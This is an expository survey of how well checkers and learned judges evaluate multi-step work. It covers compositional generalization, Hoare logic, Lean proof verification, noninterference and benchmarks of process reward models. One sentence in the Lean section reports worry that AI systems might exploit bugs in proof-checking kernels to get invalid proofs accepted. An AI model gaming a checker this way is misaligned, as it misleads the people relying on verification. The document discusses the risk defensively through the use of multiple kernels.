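In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer on many small artificial languages. In each training episode, the network sees a few instructions with their outputs and then has to carry out a new instruction in the same language. Words change their meaning from one episode to the next, so the network has to learn to work out meanings from the examples instead of memorising them. They call this training method meta-learning for compositionality.

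In a comparison with the network, 25 people studied 14 instructions made of invented words and then carried out ten new ones by arranging coloured circles. The people were right 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. On outputs longer than any in the examples, the people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The best version of the network made no mistakes when it always gave its preferred answer.

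The network also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, but this is weak evidence that it works the way people do, because Lake and Baroni had put typical human mistakes in the training data at roughly the rate people make them.

With a variant of this training, error rates fell below 1% on the parts of SCAN and COGS that test new words and new combinations of words. These results don't cover new sentence structures, where Kim and Linzen's networks did worst.

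In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) dispute that the network is systematic. When they ignored the names of words and colours, they found that 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of rules that had already occurred in the 100,000 training episodes. The network could therefore have memorised the patterns and learned only to fill in the names. However, Lake and Baroni report that it could infer some rules that were absent from training, which counts against pure memorisation.

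Woydt and colleagues also reran the network ten times on every question. In the worst episode it was right only 41% of the time, largely because it treated a word that meant "twice" as if it meant "thrice", even though the examples contained enough information to tell the two apart. People make mistakes too, but a high average can hide languages in which the network misunderstands a basic word. Inputs were limited to ten words and outputs to eight circles, so the experiment couldn't show what happens on long instructions.

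One reason Woydt and colleagues blame the training is that the network answers at once, without checking its guess against the examples. They see more promise in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out and revise intermediate steps.

### Two-step questions for language models

Tests on large language models can't control the training data so tightly, so they check whether a model that can give the parts of an answer can also combine them. A model may correctly answer who wrote *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and when John Boyne was born, yet fail when asked directly for the birth year of the book's author. Press and colleagues documented this "compositionality gap" in GPT-3 models in 2022. Woydt and colleagues also cite *Faith and Fate*, in which Dziri and colleagues used multiplication and logic puzzles to show the limits of transformers. The models in both studies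 are now several generations old.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the test on newer models. They define the gap as how often a model gets the whole question wrong when it gets every part right. The models saw ten examples of a task and then answered a new question from the same task. This table covers four tasks with 100 questions each.

| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
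|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better up to a point, but Llama 3 showed no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The largest proportional reduction came with a reasoning model, o4-mini, whose gap was little more than a third of GPT-4o's. Khandelwal and Pavlick can't tell exactly why, because OpenAI hasn't published how o4-mini works. Both reasoning models date from early 2025, so these figures probably overstate the gap for models of late 2026.

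Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a small Llama 3 model on 18 tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. Across the tasks, how often the model got all the parts right had no correlation with how often it also got the whole right (r² = 0.00). This result compares tasks for a single model, so when comparing two models, the one that is better on the parts might still be better on the whole tasks.

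One reason for the mismatch may be that the model reached some answers without going through the steps on which the researchers had tested it. When it translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, they could detect the English opposite inside the model at an intermediate stage. But when it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, they usually found no trace of the director.

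### A judge tested on new combinations

*Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (Kim, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2021) turned CFQ into a test of judging. Networks classify whether a question and a database query mean the same thing. Each question has one correct query and three wrong ones.

In the hard version, the wrong queries are near misses, taken from mistakes that networks made when translating the question. For example, one question is whether the founder of company M0 produced film M1, and the wrong query checks whether the founder of M1 produced M0. This resembles a relational fault, because the query contains all the right names and relations but connects them wrongly.

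Kim and colleagues report accuracy and F1 score. We can calculate approximate error rates from these and the share of correct queries, which is one in four. Here are the results for a six-layer transformer.

| | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 84.1% |
| Detection rate (wrong queries rejected) | 96% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate (correct queries rejected) | 5% | 48% |
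| Discrimination | 0.91 | 0.47 |

The transformer caught wrong queries about as often as before, but it now rejected almost half of the correct ones. The drop in accuracy understates this problem, partly because a judge that rejected everything would score 75%. A more lenient cut-off wouldn't fully solve it, because the chance that a correct query scored higher than a wrong one also fell, from 99% to 87%.

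Accuracy depended heavily on the choice of wrong answers. When Kim and colleagues paired questions with random queries instead of near misses, their networks were 95% to 99% accurate even on new combinations. A developer who tested a judge only on obvious errors could easily miss its weakness on new combinations.

A larger network barely helped. A transformer with two layers scored 83.6%, and one with six layers scored 84.1%. Kim and colleagues got a larger gain by giving a transformer the grammatical structure of the question and the query, and letting it relate only words that were linked in that structure or named the same thing. Accuracy on new combinations rose to 91.7%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 21%. These restrictions only removed connections between words, so the network must have been capable of better judgements than it had learned to make by itself.

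These were small networks without the broad training of a language model, and they gave one verdict per query. The experiment therefore shows that judges can be less accurate on new combinations, but it doesn't compare their accuracy on steps with their accuracy on compositions of those steps.

The same design would suit a judge of agents. The test runs would contain the same actions as the runs used to train or tune the judge, in similar proportions but in different combinations. Longer runs would form a separate test, to keep the effect of length separate from the effect of novelty. The faulty runs would be almost correct, and the developer would report how often the judge accepts faulty runs and rejects correct ones in each group.

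A single average can hide poor accuracy on new combinations. If one item in twenty were a new combination and the rest were familiar, the six-layer transformer's overall accuracy would be 95.2%, close to its 95.8% on familiar combinations, even though it rejects about half of the correct queries that are new.

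## Formal proofs, where checking every step settles the whole

A formal proof of any length is valid if every step passes its check. Each step has explicit premises and a conclusion, and a program checks that earlier steps establish the premises that later steps use.

### Hoare's rule for joining two programs

Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), developed such a method for computer programs. He describes a piece of program by a precondition, which has to be true before it runs, and a result, which is then true when it finishes. His rule of composition joins two pieces:

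If P leads through S to Q, and Q leads through T to R, then P leads through S followed by T to R.

Here S and T are pieces of program, and P, Q and R are statements about its variables.

Hoare's example is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The variable r holds what remains of x, and q counts the subtractions. The program starts with two lines:

1. r := x (set r to the value of x)
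2. q := 0 (set q to zero)

After these lines, x = r + y × q should be true. The first line has no precondition and sets r to x, so x = r + y × 0 is true after it. The second line sets q to 0, so whatever should be true of q after it must be true of 0 before it. Hoare therefore replaces q with 0 in the desired result and gets the precondition x = r + y × 0. This is already true after the first line, so by the rule, x = r + y × q is true after both lines.

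If the second line were q := 1, it would be acceptable by itself, since it establishes x = r + y × q whenever x = r + y × 1 holds beforehand. But the first line establishes x = r + y × 0, which doesn't guarantee that precondition, so the rule doesn't apply. The fault in how the two lines relate now appears as a mismatch between two written statements. An omission shows up in the same way, since without the second line nothing establishes that x = r + y × q.

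The method works because each step has a stated precondition and result, and the checker confirms that each result satisfies the next step's precondition. The statements also have to cover everything that later steps rely on. Hoare assumes, for example, that calculating a value never changes another variable as a side effect. Agents' actions rarely come with such statements. In the earlier example of moving records to a new server, the precondition for erasing the old server would be that the new one holds every record. A checker with this precondition could reject a plan that erases the old server before copying the records, without any other information about migrations.

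The guarantee covers only what the statements describe. Hoare notes that his rules don't prove that a program finishes. If y is 0, the division program subtracts zero forever, but the proof about its result is still valid because it concerns only runs that end.

### Seventeen million lines

Lean is a language for writing formal mathematical proofs, together with software that checks them. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that its main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems, and that new proofs can cite any of them without reproving it. Like Hoare's preconditions and results, a theorem's statement lists assumptions and a conclusion. Any proof that uses the theorem has to supply the assumptions, and Lean's kernel, which does the final checking, confirms that what the proof supplies matches those assumptions.

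On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude, is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do so before mathematicians had understood the proof's ideas, and they wrote that they look forward to work that will explain them.

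In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 files when he checked the proof himself. A second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the result depends. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof, also produced with Claude, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Six kernels accepted the compact edition.

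Suppose a learned judge graded these proofs line by line and rejected a proof if it flagged any line. Suppose also that it wrongly flagged only one correct line in 100,000, a thousand times fewer than judge A in the earlier table. If its errors were independent, the formula for combined errors would give these results:

| Version | Lines | Expected false alarms | Chance of passing the correct proof |
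|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | 170 | about 1 in 10^74 |
| Readable rewrite | 300,000 | 3 | 5% |
| Compact rewrite | 76,000 | 0.76 | 47% |

All three versions prove the same theorems, so the judge's verdict would depend mainly on the proof's length. To pass the original 95% of the time, the judge could wrongly flag only about one line in 330 million. Correlated errors would loosen this requirement, but the judge would still have to be extremely reliable.

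A kernel doesn't have this problem, because it applies fixed rules instead of judging each line with a small chance of error. But a bug could let it accept an invalid proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions that Lean has had such a bug, and that some people worry AI systems will exploit others. This is one reason to use several kernels. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran checkers written by different developers in different programming languages, so a bug in one would probably not affect the rest. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

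### Whether the statement means what people think

A checker confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. That version is false, because a, b and c can all be zero, but Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement.

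People would notice this mistake when nobody could prove the theorem. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. A version that covered only exponents divisible by four would be true and far easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof.

Lean code that accompanies a paper can also pass the checker without proving the paper's main theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open question in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who knew only that the code had passed the checker could easily believe that it proved the conjecture. This is an omission fault at the level of the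 whole, since every line can be correct while the required theorem is missing.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had already reported a formal statement in Mathlib, which experts had examined. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Other statements are much harder to check. An AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which catalogues the basic building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. Those 5,600 lines are still a small part of the more than 250,000 that the file containing the statement imports.

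### Secure parts that leak together

Hoare's rule works for properties expressible as conditions on a single run. Some security properties don't have this form, such as noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what an outsider can observe. Since at least McCullough's *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), computer scientists have studied whether combinations of secure systems keep this property.

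Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, give an example with two tiny programs. The first reads a secret number and publishes a 0 if the number is even and nothing if it is odd. The second publishes a 1. They test both against a popular version of noninterference that allows a secret to affect whether a program makes progress. This version treats silence as compatible with any output, since a silent program may still be working. The first program therefore passes, although anyone who sees the 0 learns that the number is even. The second passes because it never reads the secret.

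When the programs run side by side and each is guaranteed a turn, an outsider may see a 0 followed by a 1 if the secret is even, but sees only a 1 if it is odd. These outputs differ from the first symbol, and silence no longer explains the difference, so the combination fails the test that both programs passed. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld prove that programs that pass a stricter version of the test, which also forbids leaks through progress, still pass it when combined this way. The first program would fail that version on its own.

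McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, explains that such properties behave unusually because they depend on the set of runs a system could produce. A system in which every public output is possible with every secret input leaks nothing in this sense, because no output rules out any secret. If we remove every run except those in which the public output copies the secret, the system leaks everything, even though each remaining run was also possible in the secure system.

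So even a perfect judge of whole trajectories couldn't detect this kind of leak from one trajectory, because that requires information about what the agent would have done with a different secret. How the parts connect also matters. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback between the components, and gave a method of composition that preserves it when there is.

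### Temporal rules for agents

Although agents' actions rarely come with preconditions, a developer can write rules for a whole run and have software check them. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses such rules in temporal logic, which adds terms like "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. One rule requires that a citation eventually follows every search. Software can detect a missing citation only when the run is over, because until then the agent could still add it. Software can enforce some other rules, such as those about order, by blocking an action before the agent takes it.

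Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on tasks that required 2 to 50 calls to artificial arithmetic tools. The table shows three of them. The first two columns give the share of checks that the agents passed. The compliance score is the share of all rules they satisfied, with some rules weighted more heavily.

| Model | Inputs copied from the request | Overall order of calls | Compliance score | Correct final answers |
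|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 100% | 62% | 0.91 | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 15% | 0.74 | 94% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 99% | 69% | 0.87 | 43% |

All three models nearly always copied the inputs correctly but often broke the rules about order, so a check of each call's inputs would have missed most of the violations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually reached the right answer anyway. Elkoussy and Perez suspect that models sometimes make calls in parallel when the procedure requires them one at a time. This may be harmless in arithmetic, but it would matter if a doctor's assistant had to check for allergies before prescribing a drug.

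The compliance score is less strict than a proof checker. In Lean, a single failed check invalidates the proof, but Qwen3.5-397B scored 0.91 while failing more than a third of the checks on overall order. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that a run is acceptable.

### Why 77.6% agreement can mean almost none

Elkoussy and Perez also compared one of their rules with a language-model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Agents answered questions about where functions and classes were defined in 16 software projects. The rule counts an answer as "grounded" if every name, file path and number in it appeared in some tool's output. The judge read the whole trajectory and decided whether it supported every factual claim in the answer.

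The rule and the judge agreed on 77.6% of the 1,917 trajectories. But Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09.

The two figures differ so much because both graders called most answers ungrounded. The judge called 6.4% of the answers grounded and the rule 20.9%. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both say "grounded" 1.3% of the time (0.064 × 0.209) and both say "ungrounded" 74.0% of the time (0.936 × 0.791). They would therefore agree on 75.4% of the answers by chance. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible:

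kappa = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.09

A judge that called every answer ungrounded would have agreed with the rule 79.1% of the time, more often than the real judge did, but its kappa would be zero.

The published rates also imply roughly how often each pair of verdicts occurred:

| | Rule: grounded | Rule: ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: grounded | 2.5% | 3.9% |
| Judge: ungrounded | 18.4% | 75.1% |

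Elkoussy and Perez take the results to show that the judge treats the rule as necessary but not sufficient. If so, every answer the judge accepted would also have passed the rule, and the judge and the rule would have agreed 85.5% of the time. But the table suggests that most of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule.

Kappa doesn't show which of the two was right, and the rule has weaknesses. A refusal passes automatically because it contains no names to check. When Elkoussy and Perez told the agents to rely only on retrieved evidence, most of the additional grounded answers from the two larger models were refusals. An answer can also make a false claim and still pass if it mentions only names the agent saw.

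People also have to write the rules, and Elkoussy and Perez warn that perfect compliance doesn't make a harmful procedure safe. Their language can't express noninterference between parallel tool calls, because each rule applies to one run at a time.

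## Grading mathematical solutions line by line

Language models usually write mathematics in ordinary prose, which a proof checker can't read, so developers rely on learned judges to grade it. Several studies of these judges measured accuracy on both steps and whole solutions.

### 800,000 labelled steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made step grading widely known. A year earlier, Uesato and colleagues had compared step labels with outcome labels on grade-school problems and found little difference in the final results. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human feedback.

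"Let's Verify Step by Step" had people label each line of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and used the labels only up to the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions had wrong final answers but high ratings from the current judge. The judge must have missed at least one mistake in each of these, so their labels were especially informative.

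The researchers then trained a process reward model, based on GPT-4, to predict whether each line of a solution was correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its lines were correct. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model on about ten times as many solutions to predict whether the final answer was right.

Lightman and colleagues tested the judges by sampling 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems and checking the final answer of the solution that each judge scored highest. That answer was right for 78.2% of the problems with the process model and 72.4% with the outcome model. Taking the most common answer, without any judge, gave 69.6%. The process model's lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

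The two judges had different training data, so the researchers also trained smaller judges on identical solutions, which the large process model labeled. Step labels again worked better than whole-solution labels, at every dataset size. The large process model also did best on more than 200 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A later study made a wider comparison, across fourteen subjects.

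These tests measure how often a judge chooses a solution with the correct final answer. They don't measure how often it finds a wrong line, or whether the solution it chooses is sound.

### One solution under three rules

Lightman and colleagues illustrate the labelling with a short problem. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. What is the numerator? The answer is 14. Here is an invented solution with a mistake:

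1. Call the numerator x, so the denominator is 3x − 7.
2. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5.
3. So 5x = 2(3x − 7).
4. So 5x = 6x − 7.
5. So x = 7.

Line 4 should be 5x = 6x − 14. Line 5 follows from line 4 as written but is false, and graders could reasonably disagree about whether to call it wrong. This is one reason many datasets label only the first mistake.

The table compares this solution with two correct ones, using invented scores. The solution in the third row uses an unusual method, and the judge's confidence is a little low on every line.

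| Solution | Line scores | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Correct | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Correct but unusual | 0.80 on every line | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

All three rules give the ordinary correct solution the highest score, so any of them would work for choosing the best solution. With a pass/fail cut-off of 0.5, only the minimum judges every solution correctly. The average passes the faulty solution and ranks it above the unusual correct one, while the product rejects the unusual correct one.

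### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) directly tests how well a judge finds errors in 3,400 solutions written by language models. The judge has to name the first wrong step in each solution or declare that there is none. At least three experts graded each solution. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three out of five experts agreed, so the benchmark probably lacks some of the hardest cases.

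Each score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a judge that accepts every solution scores zero. The four problem sets are GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and two sets at olympiad level.

| Judge | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, a process reward model | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
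| Skywork 7B, a process reward model | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
| A process reward model trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| o1-mini, a prompted reasoning model | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

Skywork's model scored slightly higher than the PRM800K model on grade-school problems but less than half as high on the hardest set, so a developer who tested only on easy problems would have chosen the worse judge for hard ones.

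The experts also found a wrong step in many solutions with a correct final answer. The share was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The solutions came from models of 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. But the trend suggests that a correct final answer is weaker evidence of correct reasoning as problems get harder.

### Why a judge can choose well and still miss errors

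Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on three kinds of step label. They measured how often each resulting judge chose a right answer from eight solutions and how well it judged individual steps on ProcessBench.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Right answers chosen | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
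| Grades from a language model | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human grades (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the judges in opposite orders. The reversal is weak evidence by itself, because the first test separates the judges by only one percentage point, and all three did worse than taking the most common answer (66.2%). But the table shows that judges can be nearly tied at choosing solutions and far apart at finding errors. The gap in finding errors was even larger between two judges with 72 billion parameters each. An outcome model chose right answers 68.9% of the time and a process model 69.3%, but their ProcessBench scores were 38.9 and 78.3.

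Labels from sampled completions help to explain the difference. Suppose a developer has a model finish the five-line solution eight times, starting after line 4. If the model corrects the mistake in one attempt and reaches 14, the developer's software labels line 4 as correct. The software can also label a correct line in a hard problem as incorrect if the model never reaches the right answer. The labels therefore depend on how good that model is at reaching the answer, which makes them useful for choosing solutions by their final answers but less useful for finding mistakes.

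The choosing test also penalizes strictness. If a judge marks down a solution that reaches the right answer through a wrong step, it may choose a solution with a wrong answer instead. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, a judge trained on a public set of sampled completions located the error 3.8% of the time. The judge trained on human grades located it 38.2% of the time, and the best process model 58.1%.

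Some public process models had also come to behave like outcome models. Four of them gave their lowest step score to the last line, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The minimum or product of their step scores therefore often depended mainly on the answer.

### From easier problems to harder ones

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) reached a more hopeful conclusion. It assumes that people can supervise easy tasks well but may be unable to supervise hard ones. The researchers trained judges on easier problems, then used the judges to choose among solutions to harder problems or to train a model on those problems. The judges helped, even though nobody had graded solutions to the harder problems.

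Later results partly support this. The PRM800K judge was trained on human grades for MATH problems only, yet it found errors in olympiad problems better than process models trained on sampled completions. But it located the first error in only 30% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions. A judge can improve the choice of solutions even if it misses most of the mistakes in them.

Scores fell further on harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent competition problems, most of which ask for something other than a short answer. Experts spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. The 72-billion-parameter process model's score for finding the first error fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model, fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and the weakest judges marked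 nearly every step correct.

More recent papers disagree about how much human grading a step judge needs. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) finds that step labels are still particularly important for locating errors, and that a judge trained on automatic substitutes for them did very badly. But in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a step judge without any grades. They used the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step, and considered several solutions together. Their judge was up to 15 percentage points better at locating first errors than the same language model grading one solution at a time.

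Rewarding a judge only for its final verdict on a solution can also improve its checking of individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this result for a judge that reasons in writing before giving its verdict.

### The same judges on steps and on whole solutions

*Hard2Verify* also directly tests whether step accuracy predicts accuracy on whole solutions. Pandit and colleagues collected step verdicts from 29 judges and counted a solution as rejected if the judge flagged any step. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on wrong ones. Guessing scores 50%.

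| Judge | Steps | Whole solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.1% | 81.9% |
| o4-mini | 74.9% | 83.9% |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 64.2% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8% | 66.8% |

Judges that ranked higher on steps generally ranked higher on whole solutions too. Across all 29 judges, the rank correlation between the two columns is 0.92, where 1 would mean identical orders. Some of this agreement is automatic, because both columns come from the same step verdicts. One exception was UniversalPRM-7B, which came 16th on steps and 28th on whole solutions.

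Every judge except UniversalPRM-7B was more accurate on whole solutions than on steps, the opposite of what the baseline formula for a single faulty step predicts. One reason is that the experts counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake, so a faulty solution could contain several wrong steps, and the judge had to flag only one of them.

The baseline's prediction is also wrong for correct solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% of correct steps. Solutions averaged 9.3 steps, so if its false alarms were independent, it would have passed about 31% of correct solutions of that length. It passed at least 81% of all correct solutions. Correct solutions may have been shorter than average, but that probably can't explain such a large difference. More likely, many of the false alarms were on correct steps in solutions that also contained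 a real mistake, where they could not make the overall verdict wrong.

Accuracy also depended on how the researchers asked the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second at judging steps but 13th when asked directly for the first wrong step, with a balanced accuracy of 52.5%. When Pandit and colleagues instead took the first error from its step-by-step verdicts, balanced accuracy rose to 66.1%.

Some errors that judges missed were omissions inside a step. One solution proved a claim for a single input and then used it for all inputs. Another divided a problem into cases and left one out. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong judge, accepted both solutions.

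### Conditional reward modelling

If each step's score is the probability that the step is right *given that all earlier steps are right*, multiplying the scores gives the probability that the whole solution is correct, even when errors aren't independent. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) train a judge to produce these scores in *Linking Process to Outcome*, and call the method conditional reward modelling.

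For each step t, the judge estimates h(t), the probability that the solution goes wrong at t if it hasn't gone wrong before. The chain rule of probability then gives

probability of no error in T steps = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The probability that the first error is at step t is h(t) multiplied by 1 − h for each earlier step. If the scores of the faulty five-line solution are values of 1 − h, the first error is at line 4 with probability 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.70, or 66%. There is a 25% chance of no error and a 9% chance that the first error is on another line.

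Zhang, Shan and colleagues write that most process reward models assess each step in isolation. The models are usually trained that way, but the judge sees the earlier steps in both *VersaPRM* and *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). Zhang, Shan and colleagues' method is new in that training adjusts the product as a whole, raising it for solutions with right answers and lowering it for the rest.

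In one test, judges chose among 128 solutions that a small model had written for each of 500 MATH problems. The conditional judge chose a correct answer 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary process model trained on the same data and 49.2% for an outcome model. With eight solutions per problem, the ordinary process model was slightly better. The conditional judge's advantage was larger, 63.0% against 58.0%, when the judge decided which partial solutions a model should continue.

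The method has two limits as a way to grade whole solutions. First, the training labels come from sampled completions, and "going wrong" means reaching a point where the solution can no longer get to the right answer. The product of the line scores therefore estimates the chance of a right answer, and a solution with a right answer may still contain a wrong step. Second, small errors in the scores accumulate. Over fifty lines, a judge that gives each line a 98% chance of not going wrong, when the true chance is 99%, would estimate 36% for the whole solution instead of 61%.

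### Judges of whole proofs

A proof has no final answer to check, so judges have to assess the argument itself. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 888 proofs written by language models, mostly at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts had analysed each proof in full. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the judge's reasons also matched the experts' analysis.

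| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Discrimination | Rejected for the right reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 0.52 | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 0.49 | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 0.43 | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 0.34 | 35.0% |

Even GPT-5.5 accepted more than a quarter of the invalid proofs, and the more lenient judges accepted over half. Kong and colleagues made the benchmark difficult on purpose by favouring plausible proofs that another model had judged inconsistently over repeated attempts. Newer judges are probably better.

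Finding the first error is less useful for such proofs, because it often isn't the error that matters. A proof may contain a slip in notation early on and a fatal gap later. The experts therefore separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. A judge that rejects a proof for any flaw will reject many sound ones.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on three sets of olympiad-level proofs, where their average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% to 87.7%. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step grading made the judges reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy dropped by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that when one step appears to have a problem, judges grading this way may overlook how the rest of the proof resolves it.

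When judges accepted faulty proofs, they often repeated the flawed argument or filled in a missing justification themselves. One of the researchers' prompts exploited this tendency by telling the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. Combining twelve verdicts from several such prompts raised one small model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% on one set.

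Grading is easier with a correct proof for comparison. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave judges a reference solution and found that they agreed with human pass/fail decisions on about 80% to 88% of 200 proofs. A judge that rejected every proof would have agreed on 71.5%. With the reference, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 at a hundredth of the cost. But even when three inexpensive judges all had to accept a proof, human graders had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs.

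Repeated grading can reduce random errors. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), a small judge's scores on 90 proofs correlated at 0.56 with human grades, and averaging five attempts raised this to 0.73. Adding two other models brought it above 0.8. But when Pandit and colleagues took a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from one small model, its step grading barely improved. Letting the model reason for longer helped a great deal.

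Another approach is to make the steps smaller. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) splits each step into single inferences and checks the suspicious ones, partly in Lean. This raised the share of olympiad-level proofs for which GPT-5.4 gave the correct verdict and located the first error, if any, from 72.3% to 81.4%. The splitting matters because Lean could prove directly that a implies c even if the proof's own argument, from a to b and then from b to c, is wrong.

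Dividing a proof into smaller steps doesn't help a judge detect what the proof leaves out. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts reviewed 137 proofs from a user study of a system that translates prose into Lean. They found 57 proofs with a wrong step and 24 that were incomplete even though every step was correct. A perfect judge of the written steps would therefore have passed 24 of the 81 flawed proofs, or 30%.

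Long proofs can also fail because their sections don't fit together. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a multi-agent system for mathematical research, gives as examples a result used under the wrong assumptions and a definition that changes between sections. The system reviews the assembled proof separately from its sections, and a single concrete fatal defect is enough to reject the proof. If the defect lies in how one section uses another, the system identifies both sections.

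## Step graders and whole-answer graders compared across fourteen subjects

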